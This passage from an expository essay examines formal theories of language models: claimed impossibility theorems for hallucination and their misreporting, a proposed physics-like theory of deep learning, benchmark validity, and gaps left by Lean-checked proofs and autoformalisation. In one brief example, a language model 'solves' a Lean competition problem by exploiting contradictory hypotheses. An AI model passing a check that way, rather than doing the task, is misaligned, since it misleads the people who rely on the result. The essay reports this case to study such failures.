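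The mathematics here is simple and shows only that guessing is the best way to take such a test. It is plausible that the tests are the main reason chatbots guess, but that is an empirical claim. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put this claim in the title of the version that appeared in *Nature* in May, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

### Two more meanings of "inevitable"

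Bowen Xu also argues that hallucination is inevitable, but his reason is David Hume's point that no amount of past experience guarantees that a prediction will be right. He distinguishes false memorisation, where a model contradicts its training data, from false generalisation, where it extends the data in the wrong way. Developers can correct the first by adjusting the model to fit the data. He considers the second inevitable in an "open world", where the future may not resemble the past and nobody has fixed the tasks in advance.

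Wrong answers about obscure birthdays fit poorly into the categories of false memorisation and false generalisation. Such an answer is false memorisation if the date was in the training data. If the date was absent, the model had nothing to generalise from, so the error doesn't match Bowen Xu's description of false generalisation as missing an answer that a person could have inferred.

He doesn't count "I don't know" as a hallucination, but objects to a model that gives that reply whenever it hasn't memorised the answer. A model that has learned that $1+1=2$ and that $x\times2=x+x$ should be able to give the value of $1\times2$. This is a good argument that useful models have to risk giving false answers, which is weaker than showing that some of their answers must be false.

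*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) describes a model's answer as the result of an auction in which parts of the network bid to influence it. The main theorem states that when the parts compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them meets four desirable conditions at once: the parts report their knowledge truthfully, every relevant part contributes, the answer is the best that this knowledge allows, and the answer expresses no more confidence than the parts supplied.

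Suppose two parts of a network each give odds of 4 to 1 for 14 April over 15 April. If the network adds their scores before applying the softmax, the odds become 16 to 1. These odds are correct if the two parts use independent evidence, but too high if both rely on the same sentence. Karpowicz calls this excess confidence hallucination, even when the answer is true, and notes that its size depends on how we divide the network into parts.

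Under this account, "I don't know" is truthful but can still be a failure. If the model has learned that someone was born in the spring of 1931, it should say so and add that it doesn't know the day. Most users would be happy with that answer, although Karpowicz thinks some would find it unsatisfying. The theorem therefore proves that several aims conflict, and avoiding false statements is only one of them. Karpowicz states that the theorem is not "a proof that every model or every query must fail".

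The table shows what each account counts as a hallucination when someone asks for an obscure person's birthday.

| Account | Confident wrong date | Lucky right guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable truth (2024) | yes | no | yes, by the definition |
| Statistical (2025) | yes | no | no |
| Open world (2025) | yes, if the date was in the training data; otherwise unclear | no | no |
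| Auction (2025) | yes, if the parts did not support it | yes, for the same reason | no, but it may withhold knowledge |

### A limit on running time

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) base their argument on how much computation a model does. They estimate that one pass through the network takes about $N^2d$ operations for an input of $N$ tokens, where $d$ is the length of each token's vector. Prompts of the same length take the same number of operations, regardless of their content. For example, a Llama model with three billion parameters always used 109,243,372,873 operations for a 17-token prompt.

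According to their theorem, if a prompt contains a task "of complexity $O(n^3)$ or higher", with $n<N$, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". The proof cites the 1965 time hierarchy theorem, under which computers can solve more problems when given enough additional time.

This proves less than the theorem claims, even for a single pass. With 17 tokens, $n$ is at most 16, so $n^3$ is at most 4,096, far below 109 billion. Since $N$ is larger than $n$, the count can rule out a task of $n^3$ steps only if $n$ is larger than $d$, which is usually in the thousands.

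The time hierarchy theorem also proves only that hard problems exist, without identifying them. Sikka and Sikka claim that a model cannot give the number of strings of length $k$ that can be formed from $n$ tokens, because listing them takes $n^k$ steps. But the number is just $n^k$, so for two tokens and length 10 it is 1,024. They also argue that checking an answer generally takes as long as finding it. Matrix multiplication, one of their own examples, is a counterexample. To check whether $AB=C$ for $n \times n$ matrices, we can pick a random vector $r$ and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. This takes about $n^2$ operations, while computing $AB$ by the ordinary method takes about $n^3$. Repeating the check a few times with new random vectors makes it very unlikely that an error goes unnoticed.

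When a model writes out its steps, its total computation grows with the length of what it writes. Sikka and Sikka say that "intuitively" they don't believe this helps, and leave a rigorous analysis for later. One of their reasons is that each pass is still limited to the same amount of computation. But a computer processor can carry out long calculations even though it does only a little work at each step. Their other reason, that models can write only so many tokens, is better. Listing all strings of 30 symbols from a two-letter alphabet would take more than a billion lines, which is too many for any current model or person.

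If the model can run code, even this limit often disappears. A program that multiplies two matrices is a few lines long whatever their size, and the computer running it does the $n^3$ operations. Sikka and Sikka accept that researchers are building composite systems to get around the limits, and that several models together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". Yet their theorem explicitly covers agents, which normally make many passes and use tools.

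The definition of hallucination is also unusually broad. It includes correct answers that a model reaches by accident, and the theorem still applies to a model that replies that the task is too long for it.

### How the conditions disappeared

Reports on the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues often reversed its conclusion. OpenAI, where three of the four authors work, summarised the paper in *Why language models hallucinate*, which lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception: "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." But heise online's *OpenAI Paper* said in its headline that hallucinations were "apparently unavoidable", although it mentioned a remedy just below. Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) quoted a Computerworld report that OpenAI had acknowledged that language models "will always produce hallucinations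 due to fundamental mathematical constraints".

The claim then reached people who had no reason to look up the theorem. Illinois Tech's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* cites the paper and Computerworld and states that "LLM hallucinations are inevitable". Its advice to check facts is sound, but the paper doesn't support the guide's reason for it. Voss (2026) still reported in September, in *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate*, that a 2025 proof had shown hallucination to be inevitable for "current LLM architectures".

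OpenAI's summary may have contributed to the confusion by also saying that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. Readers who count an unanswered question as a failure, as most tests do, could take this to mean that models will always hallucinate.

Web Directions blames this kind of distortion on headlines and argues that the researchers were careful. Kalai and colleagues were, but Xu and colleagues put the unconditional claim in their title and abstract and left most of the limits for the discussion. Later papers repeated the strong version. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls hallucination "an innate limitation rooted in the very nature of computability". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that fundamental limits and imperfect data "guarantee some baseline hallucination rate",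 but the diagonal argument gives no rate.

Both the press and one author of Sikka and Sikka's paper claimed more than the paper does. Its abstract says that models cannot carry out tasks "beyond a certain complexity". Landymore, in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, included this condition in the first sentence but not in the headline. Vishal Sikka left out the condition when he told Wired, in an interview excerpted in Briefly's *The Math on AI Agents Doesn't Add Up*, that "There is no way they can be reliable." The proof concerns a single pass without tools, and most agents don't work that way.

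## Why theorists accept unrealistic models, and how a model earns trust

Sikka and Sikka's conclusion fails for real agents because of what their model leaves out, but a model can omit details and still be useful. Physicists can derive the ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, by assuming infinitely many particles, and the law still describes the gas in a real container well.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that the same approach will work for neural networks. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". Like the gas law, it would predict overall quantities, such as a network's average error, without tracking every parameter. They see it emerging from five lines of research:

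| Line of research | Example | Parallel in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable settings | networks without non-linear steps | the hydrogen atom |
| Limits | infinitely wide layers | infinitely many gas particles |
| Empirical laws | loss falls as a power of model size, data and computation | Kepler's laws |
| Training settings | how the step size affects training | the Reynolds number, which predicts whether a flow is turbulent |
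| Universal behaviour | different models form similar internal representations | critical phenomena shared by different materials |

The smallest network without non-linear steps is $y=abx$. Its graph is always a straight line, but training it is a non-linear process because the parameters $a$ and $b$ multiply each other. Suppose the right slope is $s$, the parameters start out equal, and training moves in infinitely small steps. The product $u=ab$ then grows at the rate $2u(s-u)$. Starting from 0.001, it is halfway to a slope of 4 at time 1.0, but halfway to a slope of 1 only at time 3.5. A network that learns both slopes side by side has therefore learned half of the steeper one when it has learned less than 1% of the shallower one. Realistic networks also often learn simple patterns before complicated ones, without being designed to.

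Simon and colleagues set seven requirements for the theory, including that it must start from the rules of training, make numerical predictions that simple experiments can confirm, and state where it stops working. They care more about accurate predictions for typical cases than about guarantees for the worst case, which sets their programme apart from most theorems about expressivity and generalisation bounds. They admit that theory still "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

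### From a bowl to a neural network

One of their examples concerns the step size in gradient descent. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, start with a loss shaped like a bowl, $\tfrac12ax^2$, where $a$ is the curvature. Its slope at $x$ is $ax$, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

$$x_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta a)\,x .$$

With a curvature of 20 and a step size of 0.09, each step multiplies $x$ by −0.8. Each time, $x$ overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it, and after ten steps it is about a tenth of its original size. With a step size of 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps $x$ is about six times as large as at the start. Steps of size $\eta$ move $x$ further from the bottom only when the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$.

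Close to any point, a bowl approximates the loss of a neural network. The sharpness of the loss is its curvature in the most strongly curved direction. On the traditional view, sharpness should stay below a threshold whenever training works, and for a step size of 0.01 that threshold is 200.

Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each on 5,000 images. The sharpness rose to about 200 and stayed there. In another run they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, and the sharpness rose again to the new limit of 300. They found the same pattern in many other networks, including a transformer trained on text.

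So a model with one variable correctly predicted a number in networks with many thousands of parameters, but it wrongly predicted that training would fail beyond that number. The parameters did swing back and forth by growing amounts, and the loss jumped after about 215 steps, but it then went on falling unevenly. For one standard image network, training with a step size small enough to be safe according to the model would have taken at least 16,622 steps, while a step size of 0.16 needed only 329.

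### The missing term

A bowl has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature of a network's loss changes from place to place. The loss $\tfrac12yx^2$ is a simple example, because its curvature in the $x$ direction is $y$, which is itself a parameter. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are

$$x\leftarrow(1-0.1y)\,x,\qquad y\leftarrow y-0.05x^2 ,$$

and the dividing line is 20. If we start at $x=1$ and $y=21$, $x$ swings from side to side by growing amounts. But $x^2$ is positive on both sides, so every swing lowers $y$. After ten steps $y$ has fallen to 19.9 and $x$ has grown to about 1.8 in size, and from then on the swings shrink. The instability has removed its own cause.

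Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, applied this idea, which Damian and others had published earlier, to whole training runs. If the parameters swing by an amount $x$ around an average position $\bar w$, the average gradient of the loss $L$ is approximately

$$\nabla L(\bar w)+\tfrac12\,\overline{x^2}\;\nabla S(\bar w),$$

where $S$ is the sharpness and $\overline{x^2}$ is the average squared swing. The second term acts as a penalty on sharpness. They chose the size of the swings that would hold the sharpness at $2/\eta$, and obtained an equation for the smoothed path of training.

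They compared this path with the actual training of a small image transformer. The prediction stayed close to the real parameters and gave roughly the right size for the swings. The path predicted by the standard equation, which lacks the extra term, moved further and further from the real one.

The derivation is informal, so the main reason to believe it is that it agrees with experiment. It also assumes, based on observation, that the sharpness stays near the limit, and it doesn't explain why the sharpness rises. The largest gap is that the equation describes training that uses every example at every step, which engineers almost never do. With small random batches, the sharpness doesn't always settle, and even when it does, the training settings don't always predict the value. Both papers state this restriction, so a reader who applied the $2/\eta$ rule to the training of a commercial language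 model would be going beyond what the papers claim.

### When an idealisation removes the subject

Sharpness is an easy case because researchers can compute it directly. The 2021 paper uses the word only for this curvature and disclaims any connection with generalisation, though other researchers had linked the two. "Learns from its prompt" is a harder case because even if a theory predicted the token-loss difference perfectly, we could still disagree about whether that difference is what people mean by learning.

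Infinitely wide networks show how an idealisation can go wrong. If theorists scale the initial parameters in the usual way, each parameter hardly changes during training. The network's output then depends almost linearly on its parameters, so theorists can calculate its expected error. But the network's internal representations don't change. Researchers disagree about how to define "feature learning", but Simon and colleagues note that every definition requires at least some change in these representations. Theorems about learning in this limit therefore describe networks that don't learn features.

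Theorists fixed this by making the last layer's parameters smaller, dividing them by the width instead of its square root. The two limits are equally far from a real network in size, but only the second keeps feature learning. It also led to a method for tuning the step size on a small model and reusing it on a much larger one. A model's value therefore depends less on how many unrealistic assumptions it makes than on whether any of them removes what the claim was about.

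Simon and colleagues list several unsolved problems of definition, including what a feature is and when two models have similar representations. They cite as evidence findings that different large models develop similar representations, but also recent work showing that this result depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Until researchers agree on a measure, these findings support a general theory less strongly than the experiments on step size do.

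### Useful because it is different

In *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) describe a general tension behind these cases. They point out that a formalisation must resemble the informal concept to count as a formalisation of it, but must also differ from it to reveal anything new. Two of Carnap's criteria, similarity and fruitfulness, therefore conflict. They think this mismatch is what makes a fruitful formalisation informative, rather than just a flaw to tolerate.

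Aristotle's logic is one of their examples. People in a debate argue from examples and analogies as well as by strict deduction. Aristotle defined a *syllogismos* as an argument whose conclusion follows necessarily from its premises, which excludes analogy. His formal system was narrower still, covering only arguments with two premises of forms such as "All A are B". Each step left out part of ordinary argument and made the rest easier to study.

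One way to test whether a definition has changed the subject is to compare what the old and new concepts cover, to see whether the definition is too broad or too narrow. Dutilh Novaes and Reck also suggest asking whether the new concept serves the same purposes as the old one, though they note that philosophers have explored this idea least.

Dutilh Novaes and Reck illustrate this with statistical formulas such as the Goldberg Rule, which uses a personality questionnaire to judge whether a psychiatric patient is neurotic or psychotic. The rule is right in 70% of cases, while experts are right in 55–67%. It ignores most of what a clinician would consider, but it can be used to answer the clinician's question. Dutilh Novaes and Reck offer such formulas only as an analogy, since they don't define new concepts, but the same test applies to formal models.

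By this test, the same definition can be progress for one person and fail to address another person's question. Learning theory's definition of generalisation helps someone who wants to know how a spam filter will handle more email of the same kind, but not someone who asks whether a language model can cope with unfamiliar tasks.

The purpose also matters when a definition produces theorems. The diagonal definition of hallucination does well by Carnap's standard of fruitfulness, since it supports a theorem about every computable model. Dutilh Novaes and Reck think a fruitful definition should also produce new knowledge about the phenomenon the informal concept describes. People who worry about hallucination want to know when to distrust an answer, and the diagonal theorem doesn't help them.

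### Two arguments that a definition fits

Nobody can prove that a definition captures an informal concept, because the concept isn't mathematical. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) describes two arguments that come close to a proof.

In a convergence argument, people start from different definitions and find that the definitions are equivalent. In the 1930s, logicians defined computability through Turing's machines, Church's lambda calculus and general recursive functions, and all three definitions turned out to cover the same functions. In an argument by derivation, people agree on the conditions any acceptable definition must satisfy, then prove that only one definition satisfies them. Bordt and colleagues cite Cox's theorem, which shows that degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability if they meet certain requirements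 for being reasonable.

Convergence fails for attention as a measure of importance. Bordt and colleagues observe that methods for finding the important features of an input often give very different answers, which they call divergence. The weak agreement between attention weights and gradients in the 2019 experiments is an example.

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that only one way of dividing a result among its contributors meets a short list of conditions. Two of them are that the shares add up to the whole result and that a contributor who never makes a difference gets nothing. The proof doesn't select attention weights, because they violate the second condition. A token can have a large weight even if later layers discard its value vector.

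Shapley's formula is the basis of SHAP, a popular method for explaining predictions. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a film review contains "dull" or "waste", and 0 otherwise. For a review with both words, SHAP gives each word

$$\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac12 ,$$

which averages the difference it makes when added first and when added second. Deleting either word alone changes nothing, so a deletion test scores both at zero. The condition that shares add up to the whole result excludes the deletion test from the start. That is reasonable for importance as contribution, but not for importance as dependence. The derivation settles the matter only for people who already agree about the meaning.

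Theories of what transformers can compute have moved closer to agreement. Softmax attention at fixed precision, leftmost hard attention and a class of simple automata turned out to be equally powerful. But this agreement depends on small details of the models. Breaking ties to the right instead of the left changes what hard attention can compute, whereas a Turing machine gains no power from a second tape. Such differences are one reason seven theories of transformers could make conflicting predictions about the same tasks.

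In-context learning currently has no convergence argument, because two measures of it moved in opposite directions during training: few-shot performance rose while the token-loss difference fell. De Finetti's theorem offers a kind of derivation, but only for forecasters who treat the examples as exchangeable. It doesn't define learning, since a student who gives too much weight to the latest example doesn't treat the examples as exchangeable but has still learned something.

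Of the three concepts, generalisation has the clearest interpretation, at least in its narrow sense. Bordt and colleagues count the generalisation error among the quantities with a clear interpretation, because a low error means the model will probably label a new observation from the same distribution correctly. The generalisation gap does not have this interpretation. For longer inputs or new tasks, researchers would first have to agree which inputs and tasks should count.

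### Define the concept before choosing the test

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt their methods to AI and distinguish four levels:

- the background concept, which includes everything people mean by a term;
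- the systematised concept, an explicit definition that connects the term to things one can observe;
- the instruments, such as test questions and scoring rules;
- the measurements that the instruments produce.

They argue that AI researchers often jump from the background concept to the instruments, which makes it hard to tell a bad definition from a bad test. Suppose researchers want to count demeaning statements about social groups in a chatbot's output. If their definition omits slurs, better software won't help. If a bug leaves one type of statement out of the total, they can keep the definition and fix the software. People without technical training can point out the missing slurs, but only if the researchers have written the definition down.

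*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) illustrates why the purpose has to come first. A software engineer may test a model's mathematical ability to find out how accurate it will be in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking. A score useful to the engineer may be of little use to the scientist.

For in-context learning, a systematised concept might be "improvement at a task because of the examples in the prompt, with the weights unchanged". A suitable instrument would compare scores with and without examples, instead of recording few-shot accuracy alone. Researchers would also need to check whether the model learned anything from the examples beyond the required answer format.

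Psychologists say a test has construct validity when it measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the papers used a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

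Branford and Kraft conclude from such findings that many benchmarks are "largely useless" or misleading. This is too strong, because a test can be valid even if its authors never showed that it was. But the 53.4% may be too high, since it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design reflected what users want.

The review also depended on judgement. When two experts assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore less certain than their decimal places suggest, but such disagreement alone cannot explain so large a shortage of statistical tests.

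## What a computer-checked proof leaves unchecked

Once a computer has checked every step of a proof, nobody needs to reread it, but somebody still has to read the theorem's statement, because a correctly proved theorem can be about the wrong thing. This risk has grown now that AI systems write and check proofs at research level. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a system that turns research papers into proofs a computer can check. Theo did this for the main theorems of seven papers, five of them from a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and exposed a gap in one published proof.

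### What Lean guarantees

Theo writes its proofs for Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A small component called the kernel does the checking, and it applies the same checks whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. Most projects build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions, the hypotheses and any axioms the author has added. For five of the seven papers, Theo added results from earlier work as axioms.

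Lean would have rejected Naim and Asher's proof that efficient attention is never negative, because the claim is false. But it would have accepted the formula in which Baptista and colleagues multiply the scores of later tokens by zero, which leaves those tokens with a positive weight. The formula is a valid definition, but not of causal attention, and Lean doesn't check whether a definition matches its name.

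### A theorem about no model at all

A theorem can also be true because it covers nothing. Suppose someone proves that a trained model never hallucinates if, on every text of two or more tokens, its attention weights satisfy

$$\alpha_t>0\ \text{ for every } t,\qquad \sum_t \alpha_t=1,\qquad \alpha_s=1\ \text{ for some } s .$$

The first condition describes softmax attention and the third describes hard attention, so each looks familiar, but they cannot both hold. If one weight is 1 and the total is 1, the others must sum to zero, which is impossible because they are all positive. Anything can be proved from contradictory conditions, so the theorem holds for "every trained model" of this kind even though no such model exists.

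To check that the theorem is not vacuous, we can replace its conclusion, "never hallucinates", with "0 = 1". If Lean still accepts a proof, the hypotheses contradict each other. If we weaken the third condition to $\alpha_s\ge0.9$, the weights 0.95 and 0.05 satisfy all three conditions, and the proof no longer works.

In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) automate this check by replacing the conclusion with a placeholder that has no known properties and rerunning the original proof. They added the check after a failure with a Lean theorem about the zeros of a certain function. The theorem assumed a list of all the zeros in one region, ordered by increasing real part, whereas the source had ordered them by absolute value. The real parts of these zeros get arbitrarily close to zero, so no zero can come first in the list, just as there is no smallest positive fraction. The proof compiled,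 and every language model they used as a judge had accepted the statement.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a similar case in a competition problem about repeating words. The Lean version of "minimal period" allowed a period of zero, and every word matches itself when shifted by zero places. This made the hypotheses contradictory, and a language model "solved" the problem by deriving the contradiction.

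A program can fail to find a contradiction in a theorem's hypotheses even when there is one. An example that satisfies the hypotheses proves that they are consistent, but it can be hard to construct. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper with a Lean proof, calls vacuity the most important failure that successful compilation cannot exclude. It names the spaces that would serve as examples and acknowledges that nobody has yet constructed them in Lean. A trivial example gives little assurance that a theorem applies to the cases of interest. If the attention theorem covered one-token texts, that token's weight would be 1 and all three conditions would hold, but only for those texts, which are of no interest.

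### Comparing the statement with what was meant

Most mistranslations are not vacuous. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use the theorem that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set $K$ attains its maximum, where $K$ is not empty. The first formula below expresses this, and the second has the quantifiers in the wrong order:

$$\exists x\in K\ \forall y\in K:\ f(y)\le f(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall y\in K\ \exists x\in K:\ f(y)\le f(x).$$

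The second is true of every function, because we can choose $x=y$. Lean accepts proofs of both. A third version keeps the right order but omits the requirement that $K$ is not empty, which makes it false.

One test for such mistakes is back-translation, in which one language model turns the Lean statement into prose and another compares the result with the original. Both Theo and the system of Mei and Douglas first remove the comments from the code, since these often describe what the statement was supposed to mean. Both also have a model compare the original directly with the Lean code.

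A reviewer can also test a formal statement by altering it. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example $n-m+m=n$ for whole numbers with $m\le n$. Without the condition $m\le n$, the paper's tool finds a counterexample at $n=0$ and $m=1$, where the left side equals 1 in Lean. This happens because Lean's subtraction on the numbers 0, 1, 2, … stops at zero, so $0-1=0$. The counterexample shows that the condition is necessary and that the minus sign differs from ordinary subtraction. If the original proof still works without a condition, the proof never used it, which may mean that the statement is wrong.

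Definitions need tests too, so before using a new one, Theo tries to prove simple facts that should follow from it. For causal attention, he might try to prove that changing a later token leaves the output at an earlier position unchanged. Nobody could prove this from the formula that multiplies scores by zero, so the test would reveal the mistake.

### How often the checks miss a changed meaning

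Compiling is weak evidence that a translation keeps the original meaning. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested automatic translation on 227 graduate-level statements. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced Lean code that compiled for 87.2% of them but was faithful for only 57.7%, so about a third of the translations that compiled had the wrong meaning. Published formal statements can also be wrong. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in a popular benchmark.

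Mei and Douglas compared automatic judges on three collections of statements that already had labels. For each judge, the table shows the share of wrong statements it accepted, then the share of correct statements it flagged.

| Judge | Special functions (289 wrong, 182 correct) | Graduate problems (106 wrong, 245 correct) | Undergraduate problems (204 wrong, 163 correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10% / 18% | 9% / 11% | 13% / 8% |
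| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25% / 12% | 23% / 3% | 22% / 1% |
| Combined checks | 2% / 45% | 3% / 38% | 7% / 15% |

The combined method uses language models, numerical tests and the vacuity check, and flags a statement if any of them detects a problem. It misses fewer errors but sends many more statements labelled correct to a human. Some of these flags were justified. Expert review found real defects in 61 of the graduate problems labelled correct, and in 43 of these the mistake was in the original prose.

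Mohammad and Sheikh report lower detection rates. They built about 2,000 pairs of prose and Lean statements, many with deliberate changes of meaning. A language-model judge caught 63.3% of the changed statements and back-translation caught 58.9%. But they allowed only 3% false alarms, far fewer than GPT-5.5 raised in the table, so the results are not directly comparable. Their own method, which tests which consequences follow from the Lean statement, caught 89.6%. These figures need some caution because the paper's abstract and results table disagree about which simple baseline caught 41.2%.

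Evidence from the kernel is more reliable than a language-model judge but exposes far fewer unfaithful statements. Che and colleagues took 1,527 labelled statements and flagged those for which their tool found a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses. Of the 47 flagged, 45 were labelled unfaithful. The other two were labelled faithful but are false at $n=0$, so those two labels may be wrong. Even when unnecessary hypotheses also counted as evidence, the kernel exposed only 5–8% of the unfaithful statements, whereas a language-model judge caught 87%. Most of the unfaithful statements that the kernel evidence missed were true and consistent but "about the wrong thing".

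*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed benchmark. Four experts spent about eight person-months matching phrases in 460 prose statements to pieces of Lean, and marked each of the 4,982 matches as faithful or not. In one example, a textbook uses $\mathbf F$ for either the real or the complex numbers, but the Lean version covers only the complex ones. A reader can't see this mismatch from the sentence alone, because the book explains the symbol much earlier.

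GPT-6 Astra gave the right overall verdict 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. A model can therefore be right that a statement is unfaithful and still miss most of what needs repair. Repeating the test helped little. On average, the eight models in the study missed nearly two thirds of the defects in all three attempts.

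Feng and colleagues then withheld the surrounding text for some statements, so the correct verdict was that nobody could tell. GPT-6 Astra gave that verdict in only 28.2% of these cases. It could usually judge each possible reading correctly when someone spelled it out, but otherwise it chose one itself.

Automatic checks do better when people have already specified the intended meaning. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) tests whether hidden statements follow from a translation. Two experts approved every translation it accepted, and it accepted at least 88.9% of those the experts approved.

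### Lean libraries for learning theory and neural networks

Machine-learning theory has its own conventions that can change a statement's meaning. Suppose a model's loss is $2^k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, for $k=1,2,3,\dots$. Its expected loss is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}2^{-k}\cdot2^k=1+1+1+\cdots=\infty .$$

Mathlib sets the ordinary integral of a function to 0 when no finite value exists. If we write the expected loss as such an integral, Lean can prove that a model whose true expected loss is infinite has an expected loss of at most 0.01. The loss of a language model has no upper limit, so a theorem about its expected loss needs an explicit condition that the expected loss is finite.

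Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, built a Lean library for statistical learning theory, the field that produces generalisation bounds. People planned the proofs and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out the details. The work took about 500 supervised hours and produced some 30,000 lines with no unproved steps or added axioms. One of their theorems uses how steeply a function changes to limit how unevenly its values can be spread. The Lean version requires a certain integral to be finite, a condition that their prose version doesn't mention. They found that textbooks routinely leave out such conditions. In ordinary mathematics, this one follows from the theorem itself when the other averages are finite, so the Lean theorem assumes slightly more than it needs to.

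A bound can be uninformative even when a computer has checked its proof. In 2025, Sonoda and colleagues checked bounds based on Rademacher complexity in Lean. For a class of networks that can fit random labels, such a bound is vacuous.

Engineers usually write a neural network in one program and export it to another for verification. If the two programs treat padding, masks or rounding differently, the guarantee applies to a different network from the one they run. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lets people define a network once in Lean, then run it, train it and prove things about it from that same definition. The definition can use exact numbers or the rounded 32-bit numbers that computers use. In Li and Cotterell's theorem, that choice changed what softmax attention could compute. TorchLean marks the fast code for graphics chips as outside the proofs.

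### Papers that separate the checked from the unchecked

Some theorists now state which parts of their papers Lean has checked. *Power Law Graph Attention* (Gokden, 2026) labels every claim as a theorem, a conditional theorem, a measurement or a conjecture. The paper studies a form of attention that computes a matrix $G$ from the input and scores a query against a key with $q^\top Gk$ instead of $q\cdot k$. Lean has checked that ordinary attention is a special case, in the sense that the two scores are equal when $G$ is the identity matrix.

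The more surprising claim is that trained models hardly use this flexibility, because $G$ comes out almost the same for every input. If it were exactly the same, one could store $G$ and discard the part of the network that computes it. Gokden proves this conditional statement, but the evidence that $G$ is nearly constant comes from measurement. On the models tested, $G$ varied by about one part in a million or less, and the error bounds are too loose to guarantee that the model's output would stay the same if a stored $G$ were used. A reader who saw only "machine-checked in Lean" in the abstract might think that the claim about trained models had been proved.

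Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) used Lean to check both main theorems in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. The theorems concern tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of network, and one of them rules out a type of bad solution in which training could get stuck. They discuss separately, in prose, whether these networks resemble real ones. They want a simplified model that computes its answers quickly and can represent tasks that are hard to learn, such as parity. Networks without non-linear steps cannot represent such tasks, so a theorem about them cannot explain why training succeeds on some tasks and fails on parity. This is a good reason to prefer tree tensor networks, but Lean could not check it.

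*PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a system that checks with a paper's authors what they meant. It reviews the paper, proposes repairs and translates the results into Lean, using libraries for statistics, learning theory and optimisation. In one statistics paper by the system's developers, five of the seven results were false as printed. In a counterexample to one of them, the paper's formula gave an effect of 3/2 when the true effect was 3/4. The system also recorded 94 interpretations that the paper had left implicit and raised four points that only the authors could settle. All seven results now have Lean proofs, but several of the proved versions are weaker than the originals.

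### When AI chooses the assumptions

AI systems also write new theory, which requires them to choose assumptions as well as find proofs. In *VALG*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested such a system on nine questions from open problems posed at COLT, a learning theory conference. Before attempting a proof, VALG fixes the definitions, the assumptions and one goal. If the goal turns out to be unreachable, it opens a new version and records how that version differs from the original question.

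For two of the nine questions, VALG produced theorems that matched the original scope. For the other seven, it produced special cases, results about restricted methods, or theorems with extra conditions. One question was whether an algorithm can recover a table of numbers built from $r$ hidden components while using far fewer than $r^2$ components of its own. VALG's theorem shows that about $r^{5/3}$ are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. But it assumes that, before random noise is added, the hidden components are almost perpendicular and differ in strength by at most 0.125%.

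A separate AI agent gave this result 6.5 out of 10 for progress on the original question. The scoring rules penalise drift from that question by capping the score at 3 for a theorem that assumes the central unsolved part, and at 7 for one that omits a central quantifier. The proofs are in prose, and language models reviewed them before people "roughly audited" them. Checking the proofs in Lean could make them more certain, but it would not test the near-perpendicular assumption.

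VALG has AI reviewers check the proofs, but it can pause for a human expert while choosing the question and assumptions, because its developers say this stage needs "open-ended judgments about research value". In automatic mode, the system approves these choices itself.

### Two gaps between a model and a Lean theorem

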